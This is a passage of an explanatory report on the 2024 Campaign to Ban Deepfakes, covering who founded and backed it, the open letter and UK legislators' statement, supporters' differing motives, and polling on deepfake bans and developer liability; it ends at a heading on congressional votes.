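# The Campaign to Ban Deepfakes: who backed it, and why its support crossed political lines

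## What the campaign was and how its support was gathered

The Campaign to Ban Deepfakes was a coalition of organisations that in 2024 called on governments to outlaw deepfakes and hold everyone involved in producing them legally responsible, including the companies that build the AI models. Its founders included the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US-based non-profit best known for its 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in advanced AI development, and ControlAI, a British group that campaigns against building AI too powerful for people to control. Performers, women's organisations and student activists joined them. Alongside the coalition, more than 1,600 individuals have signed an open letter with closely related demands, and about sixty British legislators endorsed a statement that ControlAI wrote.

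The open letter, *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024), defines deepfakes as AI-generated voices, images and videos that are non-consensual or "grossly misleading" and that "a reasonable person would mistake as real". The definition excludes slight touch-ups, as well as harmless entertainment or satire that people can easily recognise as synthetic.

The definition of "deepfake" varied slightly between the campaign's texts. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, written for legislators, applies the word only to fakes of real people and includes their purposes in the definition: sexual imagery, fraud and the undermining of democracy. The definitions give the same result for the cases that were in the news at the time, but can differ in borderline cases. A sexual image of an invented child is not a fake of a real person, yet the open letter's first demand concerns such images. A crude fake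 nude of a real classmate might fail the letter's reasonable-person test, however much harm it did.

In late 2023, fake pornographic images of female students circulated at a high school in New Jersey. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in which a synthetic copy of President Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. A few days later, explicit fakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread so widely that the social network X temporarily blocked searches for her name, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Year of Fake* (2024). Advocates quickly cited the Swift case to argue for new laws, and Scientific American's *Tougher AI Policies Could Protect Taylor Swift—And Everyone Else—From Deepfakes* (2024) includes some of their calls for a ban.

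The three lists of support were separate, though the campaigners' own publicity mixed them together. In its newsletter *FLI x The Elders, and #BanDeepfakes*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced the coalition, cited the open letter's signatories as a sign that the campaign was catching on, and asked readers to sign. Some names appear on two lists. The psychologist Steven Pinker, for example, signed the letter and supported the Campaign. But a legislator who endorsed ControlAI's statement had not agreed to the letter's demands, and a union that joined the Campaign had not signed anything on behalf of its members.

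### The UK statement

ControlAI acted first. Its *Campaign against Deepfakes* dates the group's work on the subject from December 2023 to June 2024. According to its press list, its director, Andrea Miotti, discussed deepfakes on television on 11 January 2024, before the Biden calls and the Swift images. On 31 January the group published a short policy post, *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024), which set out the idea that all three lists came to share.

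ControlAI argued that the law has to cover everyone involved in making and spreading a deepfake. A few companies supply the AI systems, other firms build products on them or offer access to them, billions of people can use those products to make deepfakes, and platforms distribute the results. ControlAI said that rules aimed only at the person who makes the deepfake do little, partly because that person is often under age. It compared its approach to the way governments already treat malware and child abuse material.

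The ControlAI statement that legislators signed is shorter and vaguer, at four brief paragraphs. It defines deepfakes, then makes its central claim that most AI-generated media is harmless but deepfakes "must be banned". It states that existing law slows the sharing of non-consensual sexual images without ending the harm, so liability must cover production as well as dissemination, and must fall on those who produce the technology, those who create or enable the content and those who help it spread. It does not specify the size of any penalty or set a test for when an AI developer has done enough. A member of parliament could endorse it without deciding whether a negligent AI company should face a fine, a lawsuit or a prosecution.

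ControlAI's web page invited MPs and members of the House of Lords to send a quick email if they were happy to appear, with name and photograph, "as a supporter of action against deepfakes". That wording is much milder than the call for a ban in the text above it. For legislators willing to do more, the group had drafted an amendment and listed bills to which an MP might attach it. With the help of parliamentary lawyers, it had also prepared a complete bill that an MP could introduce as a Private Member's Bill, which comes from an individual member rather than the government.

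ControlAI claims 64 legislators as supporters, but its page lists 63: 41 MPs, 11 members of the House of Lords and 11 members of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The group was public by mid-February 2024. ControlAI lists among its achievements a Scottish Parliament motion, dated 29 February, that backed the organisation by name. A single member can lodge such a motion, and ControlAI mentions no vote on it, so it is weaker evidence of the Parliament's support than it may sound.

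### The open letter

The letter went up on OpenLetter.net, a website for petitions, on 21 February 2024. Its signatories agreed that governments must impose obligations along the whole deepfake supply chain, and that new laws should:

1. make deepfake child pornography fully criminal, "even when only fictional children are depicted";
2. set criminal penalties against "anyone who knowingly creates or knowingly facilitates the spread of harmful deepfakes";
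3. oblige "software developers and distributors" to keep their audio and visual products "from creating harmful deepfakes", and hold them liable "if their preventive measures are too easily circumvented".

The word "knowingly" protects people who pass on a fake in good faith. It does not appear in the demand on developers, who would be held responsible for weak safeguards even if they neither knew of nor wanted a particular deepfake. The signatories left lawmakers to decide what counts as "too easily". They added that such laws, if well designed, "would not need to be excessively burdensome". *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain* then gives a longer list of reasons, which signers did not have to agree with.

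Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, was the letter's lead author, according to the press release OpenLetter.net issued the same day (PR Newswire, *More than 300 international experts release open letter*, 2024). He described the letter as a way for people around the world to show support for lawmakers who were already trying to stop deepfakes.

The letter has the same title as the post that ControlAI had published three weeks earlier, and some sentences are nearly the same. Both texts call for obligations "throughout the supply chain", rely on what a reasonable person would take for real, and draw a comparison with malware. Either one borrowed from the other or both came from a common draft. The letter includes a clause on fictional children that the post lacks, and it omits ControlAI's proposal to let victims sue for damages. Even so, the letter and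 the UK statement are not evidence that two groups reached the same policy independently.

The platform that hosted the letter also came from a small circle. OpenLetter.net is a project of Survival & Flourishing Corp, a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose beyond profit), and Jaan Tallinn funds it. Tallinn co-founded Skype and FLI, an organisation that promoted the letter. Silicon UK's *Open Letter Urges AI Deepfake Regulation* also lists him among the signatories. The letter therefore began among AI-risk groups, organisations whose main worry is that advanced AI could escape human control, and spread outwards from there. Tallinn's role does not make anyone else's signature less genuine, and the site discloses his funding on the same page as the letter.

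PR Newswire's text includes thanks to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, and a research group called the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory Lab for help in "preparing or promoting" the letter, but does not specify which of them did what. FLI, ControlAI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley, ran email campaigns for the letter. FLI repeated the appeal the following week in its newsletter, which had more than 42,000 subscribers.

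OpenLetter.net relies on signers to check one another. A signer gives a name, verifies an email address and a location, and can link an account on X. The name appears on the public list immediately, and the site then asks the new signer to judge whether other people on the list are real and whether they are notable. Software turns these answers into rankings. It measures notability using comparisons between pairs of signers, and authenticity using a "trust graph", in effect a map of who vouches for whom. Because the review comes after publication, the total can include names that nobody has checked yet. Even when the process works perfectly, it establishes only that signers exist and are who they claim to be, not how carefully they read the three demands.

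The total grew fast at first:

| Date | Signatures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2024, at launch | over 300 | OpenLetter.net's press release |
| 21 February 2024, morning | over 400 | Reuters |
| 22 February 2024, afternoon | over 750 | Asianet Newsable |
| 23 February 2024 | over 850 | Bloomberg Government |
| January 2026, stored copy of the site | 1,655 | OpenLetter.net |

The Reuters figure is from Tong's *‘AI godfather’, others urge more deepfake regulation in open letter* (2024). The next two are from Asianet Newsable's *AI experts and leaders call for tighter regulations to combat deepfakes* and Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024). About half of the signatures the letter had in January 2026 therefore arrived within two days of its release. That looks more like the effect of mailing lists and a burst of news coverage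 than of a petition that kept spreading by itself.

The organisers removed at least one prominent signatory after publication. OpenLetter.net's press release lists Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, as a signatory and quotes Buolamwini at length on the need for criminal penalties, but Reuters updated its story later that day to reflect the removal. Tong gives no reason for it, and it could have been anything from a clerical error to a change of mind. Lists of signatories copied from the launch publicity therefore deserve some caution. The release is also unreliable on the growth in deepfakes. It gives 400 percent for 2019 to 2023, but the letter gives 550 percent for that period and 400 percent for sexual deepfakes between 2022 and 2023.

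### The Campaign to Ban Deepfakes

The coalition of organisations launched in the same week. *Bans on deepfakes take us only so far*, an MIT Technology Review newsletter (Heikkilä, 2024), dates the launch to Friday 23 February and names the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA and the youth group Encode Justice as participants. FLI's launch notice also lists ControlAI, the Women's Media Center and the network Women Against Violence Europe (WAVE). The coalition must have existed in some form slightly earlier, because OpenLetter.net's release of 21 February refers to organisations "associated with bandeepfakes.org", the Campaign's website.

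Organisations joined as members, while well-known individuals were "supporters". They backed a position rather than a text with numbered demands. On its project page, *Combatting Deepfakes*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) says the only effective course is for governments to ban deepfakes "at every stage of production and distribution". That includes developer liability, which makes a company that builds an AI model legally responsible for deepfakes other people make with it. Unlike the letter, the campaign had no public checking of names, and FLI and ControlAI announced who had joined without describing how they had approached them.

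FLI and ControlAI also disagree about who led the Campaign. FLI writes that "we launched" it in February 2024, and lists ControlAI as one of the expert organisations supporting it. ControlAI writes that it "spearheaded" a global coalition, made up chiefly of groups outside the AI-risk world, that backed "our policies". Their dates differ because ControlAI began its own lobbying in December 2023 and the coalition went public in February 2024. Their claims to leadership are harder to reconcile, and each organisation is describing its own achievements.

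ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) most likely founded the Campaign together, with ControlAI doing much of the early policy work and FLI doing most of the visible recruiting afterwards. ControlAI's January post came before the Campaign and sets out a position close to the Campaign's own. FLI was also arguing before the launch, in its first newsletter of 2024, for a ban on making and sharing non-consensual deepfakes and for liability for the developers and deployers of image generators. FLI later announced the Campaign's new members.

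The Campaign kept recruiting into the summer. By the end of April, according to *Building Momentum on Autonomous Weapons* from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the actor Ashley Judd had joined, along with the children's charity Plan International, the National Organization for Women (NOW), the women's rights group Equality Now and the AI Christian Partnership. NOW also became an active partner. Its media advisory of 17 July (National Organization for Women, 2024) announced that it and the Campaign would host an online round table on 23 July, with Judd, Congressman Joseph Morelle of New York and FLI's director of US policy on the panel. The singer Annie Lennox and the Artist Rights Alliance, a music-industry non-profit, joined on 2 August, according to FLI's *Artist Rights Alliance, Annie Lennox Speak Out with Ban Deepfakes Campaign* (Cumming, 2024). The Alliance already had its own appeal,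 in which more than 200 artists asked AI companies to protect musicians.

By then ControlAI had moved on to other work. It now lists deepfakes among its past campaigns, and since March 2025 its main effort has been the Direct Institutional Plan, which is about the danger of superintelligent AI. FLI has not given the Campaign an end date, and its project page was still online in November 2026, but the newest item there is an evaluation, dated 31 May 2024, of proposals in the US Congress. The more recent announcements FLI links beneath Cumming's piece are about other causes, including a call to prohibit superintelligence and a multimillion-dollar drive for AI regulation that began in February 2026. The Campaign seems to have gone quiet after the summer of 2024 without anyone formally closing it.

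## Who backed it, and what each group wanted

The open letter lists eight optional reasons, from sexual abuse and fraud to the displacement of performers. Backers who publicly explained their support usually cited one or two. They also differed on whether the law should mainly target the people who make fakes, the platforms that carry them, or the companies that build the models.

### AI researchers and AI-risk groups

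Several headlines about the letter led with Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Bengio regularly signed such appeals. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio co-signs statement calling for new laws to combat deepfakes* lists three from 2023 alone: FLI's March letter calling for a pause, a one-sentence statement in May on the risk of extinction, and an October letter asking AI companies to spend a third of their research budgets on safety and ethics. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads FLI, had also endorsed the pause.

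Despite that history, ControlAI mostly made a practical case about enforcement rather than presenting deepfakes as an early sign of AI slipping out of control. *Deepfakes are a growing threat to our democracy and our privacy* (Toura, 2024), an article that the group paid the Scottish politics magazine Holyrood to run, set out this case. British law at the time punished people for sharing sexual deepfakes to harass someone, but not for generating them. Platforms acted too late, and the fakes of Taylor Swift had more than 47 million views before they came down. Toura called for the supply-chain approach that ControlAI had already proposed, which would require safeguards from a "small number of well-funded AI companies and cloud providers".

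AI-risk groups want to regulate many of the same companies for other reasons. ControlAI had spent the last two months of 2023 campaigning against exemptions in the European Union's AI Act for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other products run. This helps explain why the group paid much more attention to developers than to offenders, though it doesn't make Toura's argument insincere.

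Tegmark wanted the companies that build or offer AI systems to "show they have taken steps to prevent deepfakes", and wanted victims to be able to sue, according to a statement in *US House of Representatives call for legal liability on Deepfakes* (Cumming, 2024). This seems to put the burden on the company to prove that it took precautions. In February 2024, the Future of Life Institute proposed that an EU directive on violence against women could make the same companies criminally liable for pornographic deepfakes. The institute sometimes connected deepfakes to larger dangers. In April 2024, Hamza Chaudhry, one of its US policy specialists, wrote an opinion piece about their power to destabilise democracy and national security, headlined "Humanity is one convincing deepfake away from a global catastrophe".

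### Critics of the technology industry, and Steven Pinker

Frances Haugen, who leaked internal Facebook documents in 2021, signed the letter. So did Jaron Lanier, a Microsoft researcher who coined the term "virtual reality", and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for doubting AI companies' claims about their products. Their reasons are hard to establish. The Decoder's *AI researchers' open letter demands action on deepfakes before they destroy democracy* gives Haugen's and Lanier's jobs but no comment from either, and the launch release names Haugen and Marcus without quoting them. All three may have agreed with the letter's point about "mass confusion", that a modern society needs information people can believe, but this is a guess from their public work. The same guess applies to Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher listed among the signatories in Creative Collaboration's *AI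 leaders, actors, and academics sign letter calling for anti-deepfake legislation* (2024).

Joy Buolamwini, the signatory whom the organisers removed on launch day, had given a much fuller explanation. In the PR Newswire release, she called for "biometric rights", argued that already marginalised people bear most of the harm, and refused to accept "digital humiliation as the tax for innovation". She wanted criminal penalties for sexual deepfakes of adults as well as children, and warned that silence would lead to a backlash against useful applications of AI.

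Whatever the reason for the removal, a complete change of mind looks unlikely. The Algorithmic Justice League's *AI Deepfakes*, a page of advice and resources, directs readers to ControlAI's petition for a ban. It also mentions that the US Senate had passed the DEFIANCE Act, a bill to let victims sue. The Senate passed it in July 2024, so Buolamwini's organisation was still recommending the petition at least five months after the removal. The page describes the petition as a call to make deepfakes illegal and hold creators accountable, without mentioning developers.

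Steven Pinker worried about fraud and about democracy, "which depends on truth". His remedy was deterrence: "Counterfeiting people should be outlawed, just like counterfeiting money or legal documents." The comparison fits the letter's criminal penalties well but fits developer liability less well, because counterfeiting laws mainly punish the forger rather than the company that sold the printing press.

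### Women's groups and child-safety advocates

Four women's organisations gave the Campaign much of its weight outside the AI world: the National Organization for Women, Equality Now, the Women's Media Center and WAVE. The actor Ashley Judd, who has been a target of sexual deepfakes, stated their case most fully. In the statement Cumming published, she argued that the problem "reflects the ease with which society sexualizes girls and women" and stands in the way of equality between the sexes. Better AI had made an existing form of abuse faster and cheaper. Judd said the only effective remedy was to hold liable the companies that develop and deploy the tools, along with creators and distributors.

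Judd said that 95 percent of deepfakes are non-consensual pornography and that 99 percent of the people in the explicit ones are girls and women. Such figures may not cover every kind of deepfake. The open letter's equivalent figure, 98 percent, comes from a report on online deepfake videos, which would not count cloned voices on phone calls. Even so, no other group could cite a harm that fell so heavily on the people it represents.

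The musician Annie Lennox joined with the same argument. She founded The Circle, a charity for marginalised women and girls, and described deepfakes as a new frontier of sexual abuse. According to Cumming, she wanted to "hold the tech companies whose AI models enable this harm accountable".

The open letter's first demand, on deepfake child pornography, addressed the main concern of child-safety advocates. Sarah Gardner, chief executive of the Heat Initiative, a group that presses technology companies to act against child sexual abuse material, told lawmakers that they had a moral duty to move quickly against "the platforms and bad actors" that let such material spread. She did not mention AI model developers, the subject of the letter's third demand, in that statement. Plan International, a charity for children and especially girls, joined the Campaign as an organisation, as did the Alliance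 to Counter Crime Online, whose name suggests an interest in fraud as well.

### Performers, students and a Christian group

SAG-AFTRA belonged to the Campaign as a union, and Creative Collaboration reports that several of its members also signed the letter as individuals. They signed a few months after a long strike in which the use of AI was a major issue. Signers from the entertainment industry included the filmmaker Chris Weitz and the actor Kristi Murdock.

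Performers worried that AI copies could take their work, a concern the other camps did not share. *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain* warns that deepfakes would "unfairly displace" the people whose performances AI companies had used as training material. Jen Jacobsen, executive director of the Artist Rights Alliance, spoke of damage to artists and their livelihoods, and asked for rules on "nonconsensual and unlicensed AI images, audio, and video". A license can settle the objection of a singer who sells the right to copy their voice at a price they like, but licensing is irrelevant to the objection to a fake nude of a schoolgirl.

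When the Alliance joined, Cumming also mentioned the Alliance's earlier appeal to AI companies and named three of its signers, Billie Eilish, Chappell Roan and Jon Bon Jovi. Signing that appeal did not make them supporters of the Campaign.

Encode Justice, a student movement for AI regulation, was a member of the Campaign, and its president, Sneha Revanur, signed the letter. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) offered journalists interviews with Revanur but did not publish a statement from the group with the offer. Students had an obvious stake, since the victims in cases like the one in New Jersey are pupils. The Christian Partnership's reasons are less clear, because FLI lists it as a member without explaining why it joined. It is the only religious body FLI names as a member, so the plural "faith groups" is inaccurate.

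### British legislators

ControlAI published the names and photographs of its UK supporters without dates or comments. The table below sorts the 63 names by affiliation in early 2024. It also compares the MPs among them with the make-up of the House of Commons on 31 January 2024, as recorded in *House of Commons* (2024), a page on TheyWorkForYou, a site that tracks how MPs vote.

| Affiliation | All names | MPs | Share of the 41 MPs | Share of Commons seats |
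|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 28 | 22 | 54% | 31% |
| Conservative | 14 | 10 | 24% | 54% |
| Scottish National Party (SNP) | 8 | 6 | 15% | 7% |
| Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP) | 3 | 0 | 0% | under 1% |
| Liberal Democrat | 2 | 1 | 2% | 2% |
| Plaid Cymru | 2 | 1 | 2% | under 1% |
| Alliance | 1 | 0 | 0% | under 1% |
| Independent, crossbench or non-affiliated | 5 | 1 | 2% | 2% |
| Other parties and the Speaker | 0 | 0 | 0% | 3% |

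A few of the party labels may surprise readers. Bambos Charalambous is a Labour MP today, but TheyWorkForYou's *Bambos Charalambous* shows that he sat as an independent from June 2023 until the end of May 2024. Baroness Morgan of Cotes, a former culture secretary, belonged to the Conservatives until 31 October 2024, according to UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career*. Baroness Foster, who once led the Democratic Unionist Party, sat in the Lords without a party, and Baroness Kidron, a campaigner for children's safety online, is a crossbencher. The other two, Rhys ab Owen in Wales and Alex Easton in Northern Ireland, were independents at the time.

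The list includes British politicians from the left and right who agree on very little. John McDonnell, Labour's shadow chancellor under Jeremy Corbyn, is on it, as is Miriam Cates, a Conservative known for traditional views on family and gender. It also includes Nadia Whittome, from Labour's left, and Danny Kruger, who led a group of right-wing Conservative MPs with Cates.

Support was still uneven across the parties. About one Labour MP in nine and one SNP MP in seven endorsed the statement, but only one Conservative in thirty-five. Part of the gap may come from the Conservatives being in government, because ministers don't normally endorse outside campaigns, but that can't explain all of it. Even if half of the party's MPs had been unable to endorse it, which is surely too many, the rate among the rest would have been about 6 percent, compared with Labour's 11 percent. The 41 MPs who endorsed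 the statement made up only 6 percent of the House.

The list splits about as sharply by sex as by party. Women make up 26 of the 41 MPs, but held only roughly a third of the seats in the House. Seven of the ten Conservatives are also women. Several supporters had worked on related subjects for years: Harriet Harman and Jess Phillips on women's rights, Caroline Nokes as chair of the Women and Equalities Committee, and Morgan as a minister for women and later as chair of a Lords inquiry into digital fraud. That suggests many of them supported ControlAI's statement out of concern about violence against women or online harm, and that AI policy was at most a secondary interest.

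Two motions in the Scottish Parliament give better evidence of motive because the members who proposed them had to write down their reasons. In *ControlAI Campaign*, Stewart (2024) listed sexual deepfakes, identity theft and threats to elections, and asked the UK government to consider making AI developers and computing providers "liable for negligence", which is more specific than anything in the UK statement. Kevin Stewart is an SNP member, and the motion's 18 supporters came from the SNP, Labour and the Greens.

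Four weeks later Pauline McNeill of Scottish Labour lodged a motion that was almost entirely about women. McNeill (2024), in *Deepfakes and Intimate Image-based Abuse*, described how a man might use AI to make sexual images of a partner or former partner in order to control, punish or discredit her. McNeill also backed ControlAI by name, but asked more loosely for obligations "throughout the supply chain". The motion, which later lapsed, drew 22 supporters, not counting duplicate entries. Two of them, Jeremy Balfour and Miles Briggs, were Conservatives. That is too few to prove anything, but it is consistent with the idea that the right found women's safety easier to support than liability for technology companies.

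Some of the legislators stayed with ControlAI when it turned from deepfakes to superintelligent AI. Kidron, Lord Browne of Ladyton and the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake all support its statement on the subject, which more than 100 UK parliamentarians have backed.

### Politicians elsewhere

Few politicians outside Britain backed the campaign, and the prominent ones were not in elected office. Andrew Yang, who signed the open letter, ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020 and then helped found the Forward Party, a centrist alternative to the two main American parties. Marietje Schaake, another signatory, was a Dutch liberal member of the European Parliament until 2019. Tong also counts two former presidents of Estonia among the supporters but does not name them.

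Two sitting members of the US House of Representatives backed the Campaign's most contentious demand, that developers be held liable for deepfakes, in remarks published on 1 October 2024 and reported by Cumming. Jake LaTurner, a Republican from Kansas, told the House that anyone with a laptop could fake realistic images, video and audio, that this threatened security and elections, and that "developers should be held liable for the harms they cause". Joseph Morelle, a Democrat from New York, called deepfakes abhorrent and also wanted their developers held liable. Neither is among the Campaign's named supporters or the letter's publicised signatories, though Morelle was on the panel announced for the National Organization for Women's round table, which took place on 30 July, a week later than planned.

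### Who was missing

ControlAI wrote that support for a ban "crosses political boundaries", and the Future of Life Institute called its coalition "politically diverse". Support among British legislators did cross party lines, though with the imbalance already described. There is much less evidence for this in the United States. The names that the organisers and the press published for the letter and the Campaign include no elected Republican and no prominent American conservative. Some lesser-known Republicans may well be among the letter's more than 1,600 signatories, but the organisers had every reason to advertise a famous one. When FLI announced a later statement against superintelligence, it put the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck near the top, as the related news beneath the piece by Cumming shows. The nearest equivalent for deepfakes is LaTurner's speech, which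 favoured developer liability but did not endorse the Campaign.

FLI doesn't name any AI companies among the members either, which is unsurprising because the Campaign wanted to make such companies liable. Some of their employees did sign the letter, and Tong mentions researchers at Google DeepMind and one from OpenAI. They signed as individuals, so their signatures didn't commit their employers.

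The published names also include no organisation of open-source developers, although the letter's third demand covers anyone who develops or distributes software that can make deepfakes. The major civil-liberties groups are absent too. One of them, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, opposes the NO FAKES Act, a related US bill on digital likenesses, and warns that the bill would push platforms to take down lawful speech.

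## Why deepfakes united people whom other AI questions divided

A performers' union and a group worried about human extinction had little in common in 2024 except their support for a ban on deepfakes. There are four plausible explanations: the campaign's texts required agreement on measures but not on reasons, deepfakes resembled crimes that nearly everyone already condemned, the victims came from both sides of politics, and voters of all parties already wanted action. All four can be true at once, but it is harder to tell which of them set deepfakes apart, because some apply just as well to AI issues on which politicians are still split.

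### Agreement on measures, not reasons

Signatories of the open letter endorsed its three demands, but the drafters noted that signers might have different reasons for doing so and might not agree with all eight reasons in the letter. Someone who cared only about fraud could sign, and so could someone who thought the point about displaced performers was wrong.

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) called this sort of arrangement an "incompletely theorized agreement," in which people accept a result, and perhaps a modest reason for it, without settling the deeper principle behind it. One of his examples is the protection of endangered species. People can support the same law whether they believe we have obligations to nature, want stable ecosystems, or hope that an obscure species will turn out to contain a medicine. In *Incompletely Theorized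 Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) wrote that when people get stuck on an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

Sunstein was most interested in agreement on particular outcomes, such as who should win a court case. But he also described people who agree on a general principle and disagree about what it requires. They agree that murder is wrong, for instance, but are divided over abortion. Legislators often rely on this kind of agreement when they set up a regulator, require its rules to be "feasible" or "reasonable", and leave others to work out what that means. In mixed cases, people agree on a moderately general rule, such as a ban on racial discrimination by the government, but not on the theory behind it or how it applies to affirmative action.

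Some of the letter's demands were more precise than others. A court could apply the demand on child pornography more or less as written. The demand that developers be liable if their safeguards are "too easily circumvented" is much closer to a vague standard like "reasonable". A signatory who wanted a simple filter on image generators and one who wanted the most capable generators off the market could both accept it. In *Bridging the Gap*, which applies Sunstein's idea to AI policy, Stix and Maas (2021) warned that an agreement worded too loosely may not reflect any convergence on policy. Their example is "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". They also saw agreements of the kind Sunstein described as a stopgap for urgent problems on which deeper agreement is a long way off.

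The backers' own statements gave reasons ranging from equality between the sexes to artists' livelihoods, which fits this explanation well, but the explanation is incomplete. The UK statement drew its supporters without any notice about differing reasons, although it was so short that it hardly needed one. More importantly, any petition can leave out its reasons. A call to ban abortion that did so would still divide people, because they disagree about the measure itself. Sunstein was also writing mainly about judges, who have to decide the case in front of them, whereas nobody had to sign anything about deepfakes. Those who signed must already have found the measures acceptable.

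### A familiar kind of crime

Part of the reason may be that the measures were not very new. Sunstein observed that people without a shared theory often reason by analogy, starting from cases they are sure about. The campaigners offered several such cases, including child sexual abuse material, counterfeit money and malware. A legislator could accept any of these comparisons without having an opinion on how capable AI would become or whether people could keep control of it.

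By 2025, nearly every U.S. state already had a law against sharing intimate images without consent, and 30 states explicitly covered sexual deepfakes, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk*. Since 2022, victims had also been able to sue in federal court over real images, but it was unclear whether they could sue over fakes.

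In a January 2024 AI Policy Institute survey of American voters, 91% wanted to hold people who make deepfake pornography legally liable, and 87% wanted to hold the companies behind the models liable. If voters agreed because deepfakes resemble existing crimes, the gap should have been larger. The institute campaigns for AI regulation and asked the question within days of the Taylor Swift images, so the 87% figure may be too high, but the wording and timing probably don't explain all of that support. The resemblance to older crimes better explains what legislators did, as their votes in 2025 show.

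Sunstein also cautioned that people may all accept an analogy and still be wrong because they have overlooked a relevant difference between the cases it compares.

### Victims on both sides

The fake robocalls in New Hampshire imitated a Democratic president. Donald Trump, a Republican, also considered himself a victim. In March 2025 he promised to sign the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a bill against non-consensual intimate images, and to use it himself, because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online" (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Congress passes Take It Down Act to combat deepfakes*, 2025).

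The bill's sponsors put much more emphasis on teenagers. Elliston Berry was 14 when a boy at her school used AI to make deepfakes of her. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who wrote the bill, said that Berry, another student named Francesca Mani and two other advocates "drove this legislation forward". Politicians usually thank victims on the day a bill passes, so his statement is only weak evidence of what changed anyone's vote. But Cruz had also brought victims to a round table with Melania Trump in March to press the House to act, which suggests he expected their stories to persuade people in both parties.

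The victims were much less evenly split by sex, as were the British MPs who endorsed ControlAI's statement, most of whom were women. A concern shared by women in different parties explains these MPs' support better than a danger that everyone faced.

Deepfakes stood out because by 2024 they had already harmed particular people, who could describe the harm to legislators. Many other AI risks, such as job losses and human extinction, also threaten both Republicans and Democrats, so a shared threat alone does not explain the support for a ban.

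### What voters thought

Both founding organisations used polls to argue that the public was behind them. ControlAI cited support for a ban "in every country surveyed" and named the UK, France, Italy and Spain. Its *Poll Results* describes the two surveys behind these figures, which it commissioned from the polling company YouGov in late 2023. YouGov also surveyed 1,136 adults in Germany, but the page gives no German result. There may be an innocent reason, such as different questions, but "every country surveyed" is not accurate as it stands.

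The figures on developer liability, which Cumming quoted for the Campaign, come from the AI Policy Institute's *Poll* of February 2024. The institute says it aims to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, partly by showing politicians that voters share its concerns. The opening paragraph of its summary mistakenly says that more than 80% of voters would hold ElevenLabs liable for the fake Biden calls, which the institute linked to the company's voice software. The results below that paragraph put the figure at 66%.

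Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (2025) reports a later online poll that the university designed and Ipsos conducted. The poll had no connection with the campaign.

| Pollster or sponsor | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ControlAI, UK | 18–19 October 2023 | 2,086 adults | Ban non-consensual deepfakes | 86% for, 5% against |
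| YouGov for ControlAI, Spain | 21–28 November 2023 | 1,110 adults | Same | 82% for, 11% against |
| YouGov for ControlAI, France | 21–28 November 2023 | 1,095 adults | Same | 77% for, 10% against |
| YouGov for ControlAI, Italy | 21–28 November 2023 | 1,052 adults | Same | 74% for, 12% against |
| AI Policy Institute, US | 26–27 January 2024 | 975 voters | Make non-consensual deepfake pornography illegal | 84% for |
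| AI Policy Institute, US | 12 February 2024 | 1,103 voters | Make AI companies liable if their models are used for political deepfakes | 70% for, 13% against (Republicans 71%, Democrats 74%, independents 63% for) |
| Ipsos for Boston University, US | 22–25 August 2025 | US public, ±3.5 points | Protect people from unauthorised AI replicas of their voice and likeness | 84% agree, 7% disagree (Republicans 84%, Democrats 90% agree) |

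The Boston result suggests that the agreement between parties was not just a product of the advocates' polling. So does a 2024 survey by the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland, whose respondents received a briefing and arguments for and against each proposal before giving their views. Afterward, 83% of Republicans and 86% of Democrats still wanted to prohibit deepfakes in campaign advertisements. There is less independent evidence of public support for developer liability. The Boston researchers asked whether social media platforms should have to remove deepfakes (81% agreed), but not whether the makers of AI models should be liable for them.

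The wording of poll questions also matters a great deal, because few people will defend something described as "non-consensual" or "unauthorized". *Americans worry about AI in politics*, from the free-speech group FIRE, reports a May 2025 poll that presented 2,005 registered voters with a trade-off. Protecting free speech in politics was the priority for 47%, even if that meant allowing some deceptive content, while 37% gave priority to stopping the deception. FIRE, too, has a position to promote, and its question was about political content rather than sexual images. Still, the agreement about deepfakes looks much firmer when the question doesn't mention a trade-off.

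Voters agreed on many other AI questions. In the same British poll that found 86% support for a deepfake ban, 60% supported an international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports majority support for the treaty among every party's voters. In August 2025, the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found majorities in both parties for five AI regulations then before Congress. Only 26% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on society in YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), a January survey of 1,133 adults. The Institute for Family Studies, which had supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act, polled 6,200 voters and found that 71% viewed AI's effect on society negatively, according to The Washington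 Stand's *As AI ‘Nudify’ Apps Proliferate, Polls Show Strong Majority of U.S. Voters* (2026).

Public opinion therefore made it safe for politicians to oppose deepfakes, and the tiny number of people who opposed a ban made it safer still. But public opinion does not explain why politicians disagreed about other AI measures that most voters also liked.

### How Congress voted

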